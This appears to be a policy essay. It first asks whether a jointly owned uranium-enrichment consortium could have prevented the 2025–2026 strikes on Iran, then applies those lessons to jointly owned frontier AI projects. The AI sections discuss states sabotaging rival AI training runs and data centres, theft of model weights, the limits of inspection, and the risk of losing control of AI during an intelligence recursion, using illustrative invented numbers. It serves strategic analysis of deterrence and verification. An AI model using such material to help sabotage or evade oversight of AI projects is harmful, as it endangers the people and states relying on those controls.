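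Washington's stated aim in June 2025 was narrower. In the US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025* (2025), chargé d'affaires Dorothy Shea wrote that the objective was to destroy Iran's enrichment capacity and that the action was "directed solely against the Iranian nuclear programme". She complained that Iran would not stop enriching "beyond the threshold needed for peaceful, civilian power generation". A shared plant limited to reactor fuel would have met that complaint. But she also wrote that Iran's record left no basis for believing its intentions were peaceful, and shared ownership would not have changed that record.

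By 28 February 2026, the attackers had several aims besides curbing Iran's nuclear programme. Trump promised to destroy Iran's missiles and navy, stop the armed groups it supports and keep it from getting a nuclear weapon, and he told Iranians to take over their government (full text in Associated Press, *Trump urges Iranians to ‘take over your government’*, 2026). Netanyahu said that Iran was burying its nuclear and missile work where it would become "invulnerable", and that Israel wanted to help Iranians overthrow the regime (translation in Associated Press, *Read Netanyahu's full statement on Iran attacks*, 2026). Danon listed five objectives, the second of which was dismantling the nuclear programme (United Nations, *Security Council Media Stakeout*, 2026).

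| Stated reason | June 2025 | 2026 | What a jointly owned plant could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment capacity | Israel and the United States | Both, as part of a programme Iran was rebuilding | Answer it if the plant is abroad and Iran closes its own; partly answer it if the plant is small and in Iran |
| Uranium enriched to 60% | Israel; the United States objected to the level | Israel, in its terms for a deal | Nothing, unless the deal also removes the stock |
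| Secret weapons work | Israel | Both, in general terms | Little, though partners might notice odd purchases or missing engineers |
| Missiles | Israel | Both | Nothing |
| Armed groups | Israel; the United States as background | Both | Nothing |
| Navy and shipping | Neither | Both | Nothing |
| The regime | A hoped-for result, for Israel | Both | Nothing, and income from the plant might help it survive |

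Official statements are imperfect evidence of motive. The UN Charter permits self-defence against an armed attack, so both governments had a legal reason to stress Iran's missiles and past violence, whatever worried them most. But the targets are consistent with the statements. In June 2025 the United States bombed three nuclear sites. In a report to Congress on the 2026 attack, the White House (2026) listed missile sites, mine-laying capabilities, air defences and command and control, but no nuclear sites.

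Not all of these reasons were independent. In the US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026* (2026), Ambassador Michael Waltz wrote that Iran was building missiles to shield its efforts to restore the nuclear programme. If a consortium had settled the nuclear question, the missiles would have mattered less as a shield. But Netanyahu (2025) counted the missiles as a second threat of annihilation in *Historic Victory Achieved in 12 Days of Operation Rising Lion*, so Israel might still have attacked over them alone.

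### Israel's objection to the machines

Netanyahu objected to enrichment equipment in Iran, whoever owned it. In April 2025, while the US government was still deciding what it wanted, he said that a deal must dismantle all the infrastructure of Iran's nuclear programme and that Israel could not live with less, according to JNS (2025), a Jewish news agency. Otherwise, he argued, Iran could stop enriching for a while and "run out the clock" (Report, *Iran nuclear deal must remove enrichment capabilities, Netanyahu says*, 2025). He repeated the demand two weeks before the 2026 war. "There shall be no enrichment capability," he said, explaining that he meant removing the equipment as well as stopping enrichment (JNS, *Netanyahu*, 2026).

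A jointly owned plant in Iran would not have met the demand that Iran have no centrifuges, however many countries held shares. A plant abroad in which Iran only held shares could have met it. But Netanyahu also wanted all enriched uranium out of Iran, limits on its missiles and an end to its network of armed groups, so even a plant abroad would have met only part of his terms.

A different Israeli government might not have been much easier to satisfy. Yaakov Amidror, a former national security adviser, said in JINSA's *What Israel Wants From an Iran Peace Deal* that Iran must not be allowed to enrich. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the opposition leader Yair Lapid called the deal then taking shape "bad for Israel", although regional officials expected Iran to give up its highly enriched uranium as part of it. Israel had also opposed a much smaller deal three years earlier,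 according to Israel Hayom's *We told our American friends that limited understandings are unacceptable to us* (2023).

### Whether Washington could have held Israel back

The plant might have been safe from attack even if Israel disliked the consortium, as long as the United States approved of it and forbade Israel to strike.

Some evidence suggests that shared ownership could have worked as an alternative to strikes. In April 2025 Trump told Netanyahu that the United States was for now unwilling to support a strike (Reuters, cited by The New Arab). Netanyahu said that Israel would act alone if necessary (The Media Line, *Netanyahu*, 2025), but Israel waited until Trump's deadline had passed and then attacked with the help of American intelligence. In June 2026 Netanyahu again said that he would keep fighting Iran's nuclear ambitions "with an agreement, without an agreement". Yet *Israelis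 angry over U.S.-Iran peace deal lash out at Netanyahu* (Frankel, 2026) reported that the deal had constrained him before he met his war aims.

Israel has also attacked reactors without American help. It destroyed Osirak in 1981 without consulting Washington, and the Syrian reactor in 2007 after President George W. Bush had declined to bomb it. Each was a single building above ground, but Fordow was deep inside a mountain, and only the United States had bombs made for such a target. Israel could therefore start a campaign against Iran's enrichment but needed American help to finish it.

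That need gave Washington leverage, but Israel could also use an attack to draw Washington in. American bombers joined the June 2025 campaign on its tenth day. Axios' *Rubio's war remarks blow open MAGA elites' Israel split* (2026) reports that on 2 March 2026 the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said the United States had struck first because it knew Israel was about to attack and Iran would respond by hitting American forces. He later said the United States would have acted eventually anyway, in which case the Israeli plan would explain only the timing of the American attack.

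American and Israeli terms were also further apart than either government admitted. In June 2026 Netanyahu's office said Trump had promised a final agreement that would remove Iran's enriched material and dismantle its enrichment infrastructure (Dawn, *Trump vows US-Iran deal to include enriched material removal*, 2026). Iran's state news agency replied that removal was not on the table (Al-Monitor, *Iran insists on nuclear enrichment under any deal with US*, 2026). By October Vice President JD Vance was asking only for a "meaningful" reduction in enrichment capacity (Murphy, *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*, 2026).

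An agreement that Washington accepted would therefore probably have delayed an Israeli attack for as long as the president was willing to oppose one. But an enrichment plant lasts for decades, so several presidents in turn would have had to oppose an attack.

### The years under the 2015 agreement

The JCPOA comes closest to testing whether limits without shared ownership could prevent an attack. Between January 2016 and May 2018, Iran enriched uranium in a wholly Iranian plant under tight limits and close inspection, and nobody openly attacked it. Russia had agreed to work with Iran at Fordow, but on isotopes unrelated to nuclear fuel.

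| Period | US estimate of breakout time | Publicly known attacks on enrichment plants |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2015 | Two to three months, shortly before the agreement | Stuxnet, sabotage software that researchers discovered in 2010 |
| January 2016 to May 2018 | About a year | None |
| May 2018 to May 2025 | Down from about a year to under a week | Explosions at Natanz in July 2020 and April 2021 |
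| From June 2025 | Unknown | Open bombing by Israel and the United States |

No foreign state owned any part of these plants in any period, so ownership can't explain why the sabotage stopped and started again. Breakout time is a better explanation. In the invented example of an excluded state, the host has a 20% chance of turning to weapons, the harm if it succeeds is 1,000, and the threshold for attacking is 60. The excluded state therefore waits as long as the host's chance of succeeding before anyone can respond is below 30%. Foreign partners give the excluded state slightly more to lose by attacking, which raises that limit to 35%. Lengthening breakout time from a week to a year could easily lower the host's chance of succeeding by more than those five points.

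But there were no open strikes before 2016 either, or for seven years after the United States left, so the agreement can't fully explain their absence. Israel also had an easier option than bombing, which was to persuade Washington to leave the agreement. Its agents stole Iran's nuclear archive in January 2018, and Netanyahu presented the documents on television a week before Trump withdrew. Israel could also wait, because the main limits were not due to start expiring until 2026.

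Attacking Iran had also been more dangerous, because for years Israel had to expect that Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, would answer a strike with thousands of rockets. By June 2025 Netanyahu could say that Israel had "devastated" Hezbollah, and Israeli aircraft had damaged Iran's air defences in October 2024. Suppose that limits cut the host's chance of success in the example to 20%. The excluded state's expected loss from waiting is then 40, which is below the threshold of 60, so it waits. If its expected loss from attacking later falls from 90 to 60, the threshold drops to 30 and it attacks, even though the host has kept every limit.

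Before June 2025, Iran's breakout time shortened and attacking Iran became less risky. The record doesn't show which change mattered more, but it suggests that limits on enrichment, even without a consortium, would have done more to address the attackers' reasons than shared ownership without limits.

### Iran's doubts about American promises

Iran had to consider whether the other side would keep its word once Iran had weakened itself. The United States had left the JCPOA despite Iran's compliance, and the attacks of June 2025 and February 2026 each came two days before scheduled talks. Both times Washington told the Security Council that it had exhausted peaceful measures.

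DAWN (2026), an advocacy group that opposed the war, adds that Pentagon briefers told congressional staff on 1 March that Iran had not been planning to strike American forces unless Israel attacked first. If so, Iran could not have avoided the attack simply by refraining from attack itself. American officials reply that Iran was negotiating in bad faith, and its years of hiding nuclear work gave them grounds for suspicion. Those years explain why Washington wanted strong guarantees, but they did not give Iran a reason to trust Washington.

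Let q be the chance that the other side keeps the bargain, B what Iran gains if it does, and L what Iran loses if it doesn't. Iran should agree only if qB > (1 − q)L, or

q > L/(B + L).

The designs that reassure an attacker most also require the most trust from Iran. As an example with invented numbers, suppose sanctions relief is worth 100 to Iran. If Iran keeps a shared plant on its own soil, it might lose 50 if the promise of relief is broken, so it should agree if it thinks the promise has more than a 33% chance of holding. If it has closed its plants and sent its uranium abroad, it might lose 150, and the chance would need to be above 60%. The pattern holds for any other numbers.

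Calls to overthrow the regime make this worse, because Iran's leaders can trade away centrifuges but not their own government. The New Arab reported that Netanyahu's preferred model was Libya's 2003 agreement, under which Muammar Gaddafi gave up the country's weapons programmes. In 2011, NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow him.

Supporters could hope that foreign partners with money in the plant would hold Washington to its word. That hope looks weak after 2018, when the French company Total gave up its share of a large Iranian gas project to avoid American sanctions, even though France wanted to save the nuclear agreement. Iran's experience with Eurodif also gives reason to doubt it. An American stake would have been a stronger tie, but a president willing to abandon the whole agreement could have given up the stake too.

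### What the strikes achieved and left behind

Shared ownership has to be compared with bombing, which destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating in Iran in June 2025. Nobody has confirmed any enrichment there since then, and no negotiation had stopped it completely since 2006.

The attackers' later statements suggest that they did not expect the effects of the strikes to last. On 24 June 2025 Netanyahu announced a victory that would "stand for generations". Eight months later he said that Iran was rebuilding, and Trump, who had described the programme as obliterated, said the same. The public evidence of rebuilding was thin. A satellite picture from January 2026 showed a new roof over a destroyed building at Natanz, which could mean reconstruction, salvage or only concealment.

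Iran's foreign minister said in a letter that Natanz was hit twice on 1 March, during the second war (bne IntelliNews, *Iran writes to UN Security Council over strikes on nuclear sites*, 2026). The Iranian Mission to the United Nations (2026) listed 27 March attacks on a heavy-water plant near Arak and a uranium processing site at Ardakan. The Hoover Institution concludes that the two campaigns set Iran back only temporarily because it can rebuild quickly. The campaigns also left the regime in place. Ali Khamenei died in the first strikes, and Mojtaba Khamenei is now supreme leader, according to RFE/RL.

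The largest loss from the bombing was knowledge of Iran's nuclear program. Until then, inspectors could enter every nuclear site that Iran had declared. They have not returned to any of the bombed sites, and they cannot say how much of the uranium enriched to 60% survived or where it is. Iran declared an underground enrichment plant at Isfahan in 2025 but has not let the IAEA inspect it, and the agency does not know whether it contains nuclear material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026).

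In November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Iran had told the IAEA that it could not discuss monitoring while under threat of attack (Associated Press, 2026, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*). Each side is therefore waiting for the other, because the threat meant to make Iran open its sites is also the reason Iran gives for refusing.

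### The best case for a consortium

By June 2025 the United States and Iran had both accepted a regional consortium in principle. That month the United States formally complained to the Security Council about Iran's enrichment beyond the needs of power stations, which both versions of the consortium would have ended. The two governments still disagreed about where to build the enrichment plant and whether Iran would keep its own, but they had been talking for only two months, and the JCPOA had taken about two years to negotiate.

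On this view, a consortium only had to be better than bombing, which left near-weapons-grade uranium unmonitored, in unknown amounts and locations. Even a partly satisfactory plant would have kept inspectors in Iran. The JCPOA kept Iran within its limits for three and a half years, while the attackers decided to strike again eight months after the June 2025 strikes.

The claim that agreement was close is weak, because Iran still refused to give up enrichment at home, and reports from Tehran described the consortium as an undeveloped idea that nobody had raised with any particular country, according to Ynet's *Iran open to regional nuclear consortium, but will maintain own uranium enrichment*. The location of enrichment was also the disagreement that mattered most to an attacker.

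### The best case that it would have bought Iran time

Opponents can object to a consortium even if they accept that Iran would have kept its terms for years. It would have restricted Iran's uranium programme, but Iran could have gone on building missiles, repairing its air defences and digging deeper tunnels. If Iran later seized the plant or left the agreement, Israel and the United States would have faced a much harder target. The threat of force meant to deter a takeover would therefore have weakened each year.

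This is the same commitment problem that Fearon described, with missiles and tunnels as well as uranium shifting the balance. It explains why Netanyahu spoke of invulnerability, and why Danon and Sa'ar wrote of a last window. The American draft worsened the worry because Iran could have kept its own centrifuges for years while the partners built a new plant.

However, this argument would count against any agreement that leaves Iran its army, and against any bombing campaign that ends, because both give Iran time in the same sense. It also assumes that Iran would use the time to prepare for a bomb, although American intelligence had found in 2025 that Iran was not building one. The objection is strongest against a large plant in Iran with a stock of enriched uranium beside it. With the plant in Oman, Iran's own centrifuges dismantled and no secret plant, Iran would have been years from a bomb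 even with good air defences.

### When a consortium might have prevented the attacks

A consortium had a better chance of preventing the American attack of June 2025 than any other, because Washington's stated aim was limited to the nuclear programme. But changing the ownership of Natanz would not have been enough. Iran would also have had to remove or dilute its uranium enriched to 60%, accept a plant abroad or a very small one at home, and close its other enrichment plants. Unless it also opened its centrifuge workshops to inspection, the suspicion that it had a secret plant would have remained.

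To prevent the Israeli attack, the United States would also have had to refuse to help Israel, and Israel would have had to believe that the refusal would hold once the bombing began. Iran would have needed a stronger guarantee than a president's signature, such as the vote in Congress it asked for, and meaningful sanctions relief before it gave up its centrifuges. Iran rejected the location, and nobody settled the other terms.

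The attackers' reasons would have been easier to meet between 2016 and 2018, when Iran had a small stock of enriched uranium and a breakout time of a year. But the nuclear deal's limits were already in place, so a consortium would mainly have extended them past their expiry dates, in a form that Iran could accept as its own industry. The consortium would also have had to survive the American withdrawal from the deal.

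By February 2026 the conditions were much harder to meet. Iran was not known to be enriching, so there was no known working plant to share. Most of the attackers' stated reasons concerned missiles, ships, armed groups and the regime. A consortium could have prevented that war only if those reasons were secondary and a nuclear settlement would have satisfied both attackers. Netanyahu's terms for a deal suggest that a nuclear settlement alone would not have satisfied Israel.

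## What carries over to jointly owned frontier AI projects

Frontier AI systems are the most capable that anyone can build at a given time. A handful of companies, mostly American and Chinese, make them. Some strategists expect other states to attack a country that pulls far ahead in this technology, much as Israel and the United States attacked Iran. Three months after American bombers struck Fordow, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, likened sabotaging AI projects to "the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts".

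If the comparison is sound, joint ownership might do for an AI project what a consortium was supposed to do for Natanz.

### Why a state might sabotage a rival's AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It argues that a state that had it alone might design new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might even find a way around other states' nuclear deterrents. Rivals could not rely on that state's promise to behave well, so they would threaten to disable its project before it succeeded. Each great power would then hold back for fear of losing its own project. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

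Hendrycks and Khoja say the danger is greatest during an "intelligence recursion", when AI systems do AI research without human involvement. A lead of a few months could then become overwhelming. The builders might also lose control of these systems, which would threaten their allies as well as their rivals.

The argument also requires that sabotage be possible, and Hendrycks and Khoja think it is. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of chips, housed in data centres that are too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most laboratories was "remarkably lax" when they wrote, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A saboteur could start by covertly spoiling a training run, the long computation that produces a model, and move on to physical attacks if that failed.

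This is the commitment problem that Fearon and Powell described, with the recursion as the large, fast shift in power.

### Objections and replies

Fearon himself doubts that AI would shift power that far. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that no AI could make a disarming strike on a well-prepared nuclear power reliable. The attacker could never rehearse it realistically, and the defender could use decoys, randomise its behaviour or keep its systems off networks. Even a state with the best AI still could not safely invade China or the United States.

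In the same collection, the RAND political scientist Karl Mueller points out that governments act on what they believe, so one that fears a disarming strike may attack even if such a strike isn't feasible. If so, the best protection against a preventive attack might be to stop exaggerating what AI can do. Mueller recommends this to Washington, though he admits that companies looking for investors have the opposite incentive.

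Other critics accept the danger but doubt that threats of sabotage would contain it. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves in small steps, so there is no obvious moment to strike. Developers might also hide their training or spread it over many sites. A Chinese attack on an American data centre could start a nuclear war, so China might prefer to accept the risk of American superintelligence.

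Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds that neither country could hit the other's hundreds of AI-related targets without nuclear weapons. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single decisive moment. He thinks MAIM would make the two powers watch each other with near-paranoia, in what he and two colleagues had earlier called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

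Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion is a usable red line. They expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They add that vague threats can also deter, and that sabotage works even if nobody can prove who did it. They say many of the complaints are really about racing to superintelligence, which would be dangerous with or without their framework.

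The reply about vagueness is fair, but the recursion is a less clear threshold than that reply suggests. If AI systems do a quarter of a laboratory's research one year, half the next and nine tenths the year after, it is hard to say when the recursion began. Iran's case is discouraging because even enrichment levels, which are exact numbers, gave no agreed trigger. Iran enriched uranium to 60% for more than four years before anyone openly bombed its plants.

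*Against racing to AGI* (2025) identifies a different weakness. Developers will try to protect themselves against hackers and saboteurs, and if they succeed, their rivals will be able to threaten them only with missiles, which would be much more dangerous. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* notes that a regime of this kind also assumes that outsiders can detect dangerous progress and stop it in time.

Hendrycks and Khoja hope that the threat of sabotage will push states towards inspections and enforceable agreements. Iran's experience so far suggests the opposite, since inspectors have not returned to the sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. Iran is an imperfect test because MAIM assumes that both sides are vulnerable, and Iran could not do to American or Israeli nuclear sites what those countries did to Natanz. But it does show that an attacked state can respond by shutting inspectors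 out.

Several of the critics would rely on resilience and reassurance instead. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI, while dispersing and protecting their own. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes making American AI resilient enough that an attack would achieve little. These strategies could make an attack less rewarding, but they would not give the other state any say in what the leader does with its AI, whereas shared ownership might.

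### Who would share a project, and who would not

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) contains the most detailed plan for an allied project. The United States would lead a partnership of allied governments and AI companies that pooled money, chips and staff to train frontier models. Belfield bases the plan on the F-35 fighter programme, in which the American company Lockheed Martin builds an aircraft that several allies help to pay for. The programme has three tiers of membership, which determine how much technology a partner receives, which contracts its firms can bid for and how soon it gets its aircraft.

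Belfield rejects a joint American and Chinese project as "neither feasible nor desirable". Rivals can share a physics laboratory such as CERN because its work has little military use, but frontier AI is a strategic asset and the risk of espionage would be very high. China would therefore be the main state excluded from a joint project.

The allies would have some leverage over the United States. The Dutch company ASML and firms in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan dominate the middle of the chip supply chain. Canada, France and Scandinavia have cheap electricity for data centres. In principle these countries could start their own project, though Belfield doubts that those in East Asia would risk losing American military protection.

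Belfield compares the allied project with a private one and an American national one, and ranks it first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a race and resistance to misuse, second for security and last for feasibility. Belfield presents these rankings as a contribution to an unsettled debate. The argument for sharing costs has also weakened since 2024, because the largest American technology companies now finance enormous data centres themselves.

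Belfield puts peacefulness first, which is hard to reconcile with another claimed advantage, that the allies together would have a "clear lead" over China. Belfield reasons that a clear lead would remove the pressure to cut corners on safety. That may be true for the owners, but a clear lead held by an American alliance is what China would most fear. Belfield also leaves agreements with adversaries to the last of five phases, after the partnership has absorbed the remaining projects. By then most of the shift in power would already have happened.

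Mueller writes that even a multinational group without China might help reassure it, if Beijing thought that America's partners would moderate American intentions. The partners would need real power over how the United States used the AI. The F-35 program is a poor model because a country that helps pay for the aircraft has no vote on where the United States flies its own.

Unlike an allied project, the single American government project considered in Hastings-Woodhouse's *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) would exclude allies as well as China. It would need plans for sabotage, military threats and the theft of its models. If it won a decisive advantage, its leaders would have to use that advantage without violence, without provoking retaliation and without taking away other countries' sovereignty. Hastings-Woodhouse calls this "a very fine needle to thread" and thinks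 it may be impossible.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in Kreps and colleagues, propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies. Its members would agree on markings, hardware or procedures that distinguish military AI from civilian AI, without owning anything jointly. Rivals could join such a cartel more easily than a shared laboratory, and the states left out would be weaker ones. But an agreement to label military systems would not limit how powerful those systems became, so it would do little to reassure a state that feared being overtaken.

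### Where the lessons of Iran apply

These authors supply most of the facts about AI used below, but the verdicts in the table are inferences from the Iranian record.

| Part | Lesson from Iran | What differs in an AI project | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | A plant outside the host's reach reassures an attacker most | Chips stay where they are, but models can leave | Holds for chips only |
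| Product | Send it abroad and keep no stock | A copy sent abroad leaves the original behind | Reverses |
| Technology | Secrets leak, and nobody can take them back | Methods leak even more easily, but few firms make the chips | Holds |
| Takeover | Keep the plant small, so that seizure takes months to pay off | A finished model is useful at once | Weakens |
| Detection | Partners know the shared plant but can miss a secret one | Sites are easier to find, and their work is harder to judge | Partly reverses |
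| Civilian value | Assured fuel does not calm an attacker | Access to the models may | Reverses |
| Number of rivals | One excluded state is enough to spoil the plan | There would be several, some with nuclear weapons | Holds, with more force |

### Data centres and model weights

A data centre resembles a centrifuge hall in that whoever controls the site controls the machines, but it is much harder to hide. The centrifuges needed to enrich uranium for one bomb would fit in a conference room, whereas Belfield estimated that by 2030 the largest training run could need tens of millions of the best chips of 2024 and five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses.

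Belfield wants the partners to train their models at a single cluster, where several governments could monitor the work. Mueller advises avoiding any single point of failure and spreading capacity around, including among allies, to survive an attack. A joint project could not fully follow both recommendations. Iran's negotiators faced a similar choice in 2025, when moving enrichment from a mountain to an open island would have made it easier to both monitor and bomb.

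A data centre would also lack the protection that Bushehr probably had, because bombing it would spread no radioactive fallout. The presence of foreign engineers might make an attacker time its strike more carefully, as Israel did at Osirak, but that raid gives little reason to expect that their presence would deter an attack.

The greatest difference is that an AI project's product can be easily copied. A trained model consists of its weights, a file of learned numbers. If the file took up two terabytes, an illustrative size, a connection carrying ten gigabits a second would copy it in about 27 minutes, and it would fit on a pocket-sized drive. Iran has a tonne less enriched uranium after shipping a tonne to Russia, but the country hosting an AI project may still have the weights after the project sends them to a neutral country, and no inspector can prove that the host deleted every copy.

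The rule against stockpiles, the most valuable part of Iran's offer in Geneva, therefore has no counterpart in AI. But because an AI model can be copied, each owner can hold the whole product, so the host cannot get a monopoly by locking the others out. A shared enrichment plant could not offer this protection, because giving every partner its own stock of highly enriched uranium would have multiplied the number of states close to a bomb.

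Each additional copy of a model's weights is another that could be stolen. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of RAND's five security levels, and that stopping another state's best hackers would require a much higher level. Hastings-Woodhouse cites RAND's finding that companies may be unable to protect their weights from determined governments without state help.

Theft might make an attack on an AI project less likely. Wildeford and Delaney note that China could keep up by stealing American models. A defender of MAIM, commenting on their article, counted theft as a form of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two states. A. Q. Khan's theft from Urenco had the opposite effect, since it gave Iran the centrifuges that others later bombed. An AI project that leaks to its main rival may be safer from that rival's missiles than a perfectly secure one,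 though a leak to terrorists or a reckless government would also be dangerous.

### Secrets and seizure

The nearest AI equivalent to a black-box centrifuge plant is letting partners send questions to a model without giving them its weights. This hides the weights but not necessarily the methods used to build the model, because the project's researchers know those methods. If partners send their best people to work on the project, those people will learn enough to build something similar at home. But if partners send nobody, they will have little idea what the host is doing.

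The researchers would still need chips when they got home, and chips are harder to replace than centrifuges were for Iran. Belfield reports that each of the sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. A partner that supplied the chipmaking machines would therefore have much more leverage over the host than any partner had over Iran, at least until the host learned to make them itself.

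That hold works slowly, as it does in Urenco. It could stop a host from building its next data centre but would not switch off the chips already installed.

The partners' warning time depends on when the host seizes the project. If the host seizes a model in the first month of a six-month training run, the model is of limited use to it. To finish training, the host must keep the chips running and find enough skilled staff, and its partners have about five months to respond. If it seizes the finished model, it can use it the same day. By comparison, the one-reactor enrichment plant in the earlier example would have needed about 47 days.

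For uranium, the partners could lengthen that time by limiting the plant's size or its stock. With AI, the best they could do is keep the host from having a finished model that the others lack, either by giving all the owners the weights at the same time or by making the model run only with everyone's consent. Mechanisms for joint consent are still largely hypothetical. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how the United States could reassure states that fear its AI, lists escrow among its speculative options.

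Penalties for a takeover would also deter much less. Patell and Guest call this the "power shift problem". A state weighs the penalty after it has become powerful, not when it signs the agreement. If AI brings enormous economic growth, a fine that looks ruinous today may look trivial by then. Automatic sanctions like those Luers, Pickering and Walsh proposed for Natanz might not hurt a state with a decisive lead in AI at all.

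Patell and Guest add a "type shift problem", meaning that a government's intentions can change when its leaders do, or when it gets close to overwhelming power. Iran's adversaries worried about who would rule in Tehran in ten years, and China would have the same reason to worry about Washington.

### What inspectors could see

Satellites can find a five-gigawatt data centre, and few companies can supply its chips. Secret facilities, the hardest problem in Iran, should therefore be less of a problem for AI, unless developers learn to train frontier models on many small clusters. Wildeford and Delaney think developers might, and Belfield concedes that better distributed training would weaken the case for controlling AI through its chips.

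It is much harder to know what a visible data centre is doing. Inspectors at Natanz could sample the gas and learn whether it was enriched to 5% or 60%, but no measurement of a model gives as clear a result. Regulators often discover what a model can do only after its developer has trained it. Partly for that reason, they have used the amount of computing that goes into a model as a rough guide, with 10²⁶ operations as a common threshold. Belfield describes a method of sending coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip busy with an undeclared training run would fail to answer in time, so an auditor could learn that it was in use but not what it was being used for.

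According to Vaynman and Volpe, closer inspection would be difficult because the same AI can manage a supply chain or a swarm of drones, whereas nuclear technology has a narrow range of uses and visible equipment. An inspector who looked closely enough to tell how the AI was being used might also learn military and commercial secrets. They describe AI as lying in a "dead zone" for arms control.

People who train and test a model know things about it that no outside inspector could measure, so partners inside a jointly owned AI project would be more valuable than they would have been at Natanz. Their reports would also be harder to believe, because a Dutch engineer in an American AI project could offer China little more than an opinion, whereas an American engineer at Natanz could have shown Israel a reading from the pipes.

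### The economic prize and the number of rivals

Iran could buy its reactor fuel from Russia, so it could have given up enrichment without losing much electricity. With frontier AI, the economic benefit comes from the technology itself. A state asked to stay out of it would be giving up far more than Iran would have by ending enrichment, and owners would be less willing to abandon a project because of a threat.

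The value of frontier AI also gives the owners something to offer states that fear the project. Those states worry partly about being left behind, and access to the same models would help with that, whereas an assured fuel supply for Iran did nothing to calm Israel. Mueller mentions technology exchanges between American and Chinese firms as one possible form of reassurance, but warns that sharing also makes a rival more capable.

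A promise of access would raise the Eurodif problem again, because the owners could cut off the service during a dispute or keep a better model for themselves. An excluded state would probably feel safer with a copy of the weights, which nobody could take back, than with a contract.

Lawfare has published a more relaxed view of the AI competition, in which there is no finish line, AI capabilities spread even faster than earlier weapons did, and a temporary lead brings little advantage. If so, the excluded state has less to fear and there is less need for joint ownership. This is plausible if progress stays gradual, but it would not reassure a government that expected AI to improve itself recursively.

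Iran also faced only two attackers, and one of them had some power to restrain the other. An AI project could alarm several states that do not answer to each other. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models. If three excluded states each had a 10% chance of attacking in a given year and decided independently, the chance that at least one would attack that year would be about 27%.

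An open attack on a jointly owned AI project would be far more dangerous than bombing Iran was, because the likely host countries have nuclear weapons. The years of covert sabotage against Iran, from Stuxnet to the explosions at Natanz, carried less risk of war and may be the more relevant precedent for AI.

### Two owners and a third state outside

Suppose a nuclear-armed state hosts an AI project and a smaller ally co-owns it. The ally supplies money, engineers and chipmaking equipment. A third state, also nuclear-armed, is some way behind in AI and has no share in the project.

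The simple comparison used for Iran, in which the danger was that the host would break the rules, leaves something out. The outsider in this case also has to fear that both owners will keep every rule, succeed and use the result against it together. And it could suffer if they lost control of the AI. Its expected loss from waiting is therefore roughly

g × u × H + a × H

where g is the chance that the project gains a decisive lead, u is the chance that someone then uses the lead against the outsider, a is the chance of a disastrous loss of control, and H is the harm, set at 1,000 for both kinds of disaster. All the numbers are invented.

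If the host builds alone, with g at 40%, u at 25% and a at 3%, the expected loss is 100 + 30 = 130.

If the ally joins, the project has more talent and better access to chips, so g rises to 50%. The ally would usually veto an attack on the outsider, so the chance that both owners agree to one is only 10%. But there is a 20% chance that the host pushes the ally aside, and a host willing to do that has a 50% chance of attacking the outsider. So u is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50% = 18%. More supervision lowers a to 2%. The expected loss is 90 + 20 = 110.

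In a third version, the owners also give the outsider each new model as soon as they have it. A decisive lead becomes much less likely, say 15%, and the expected loss falls to 27 + 20 = 47.

An attack would remove only part of this loss. Suppose that covert sabotage removes 30% of it and a missile strike 70%.

| | Host alone | Host and ally | Host and ally, with models shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider's expected loss from waiting | 130 | 110 | 47 |
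| Benefit of covert sabotage | 39 | 33 | 14 |
| Cost of covert sabotage | 25 | 30 | 40 |
| Covert sabotage? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Benefit of a missile strike | 91 | 77 | 33 |
| Cost of a missile strike | 400 | 450 | 460 |
| Missile strike? | No | No | No |

The ally's share hardly changes the outsider's decision. It makes misuse less likely but success more likely, and the two effects largely cancel out. It also does little to deter sabotage, because the ally can retaliate only if it finds out who was responsible. Nuclear weapons rule out the missile strike in every version, whoever owns the project.

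Sharing the models with the outsider would give it less reason to sabotage the project, because it would have less to fear and would lose access to the models if its sabotage were discovered. But the owners would give up most of their lead, and many governments would refuse to do that. The outsider would also have to believe that it was receiving the real models and not inferior ones, which would be hard to check for the same reasons that inspections are difficult.

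The outsider's beliefs matter more than any of these arrangements. If the outsider became certain that the two owners would gain a decisive lead, and put the chance of hostile use at 65%, its expected loss would be 670. A missile strike would then be worth 469, more than its cost of 450. Patell and Guest likewise argue that reassurance is very difficult when a rival is sure that a decisive lead is coming and that whoever gains it would abuse it, but much easier when the rival is unsure, as real governments are likely to be.

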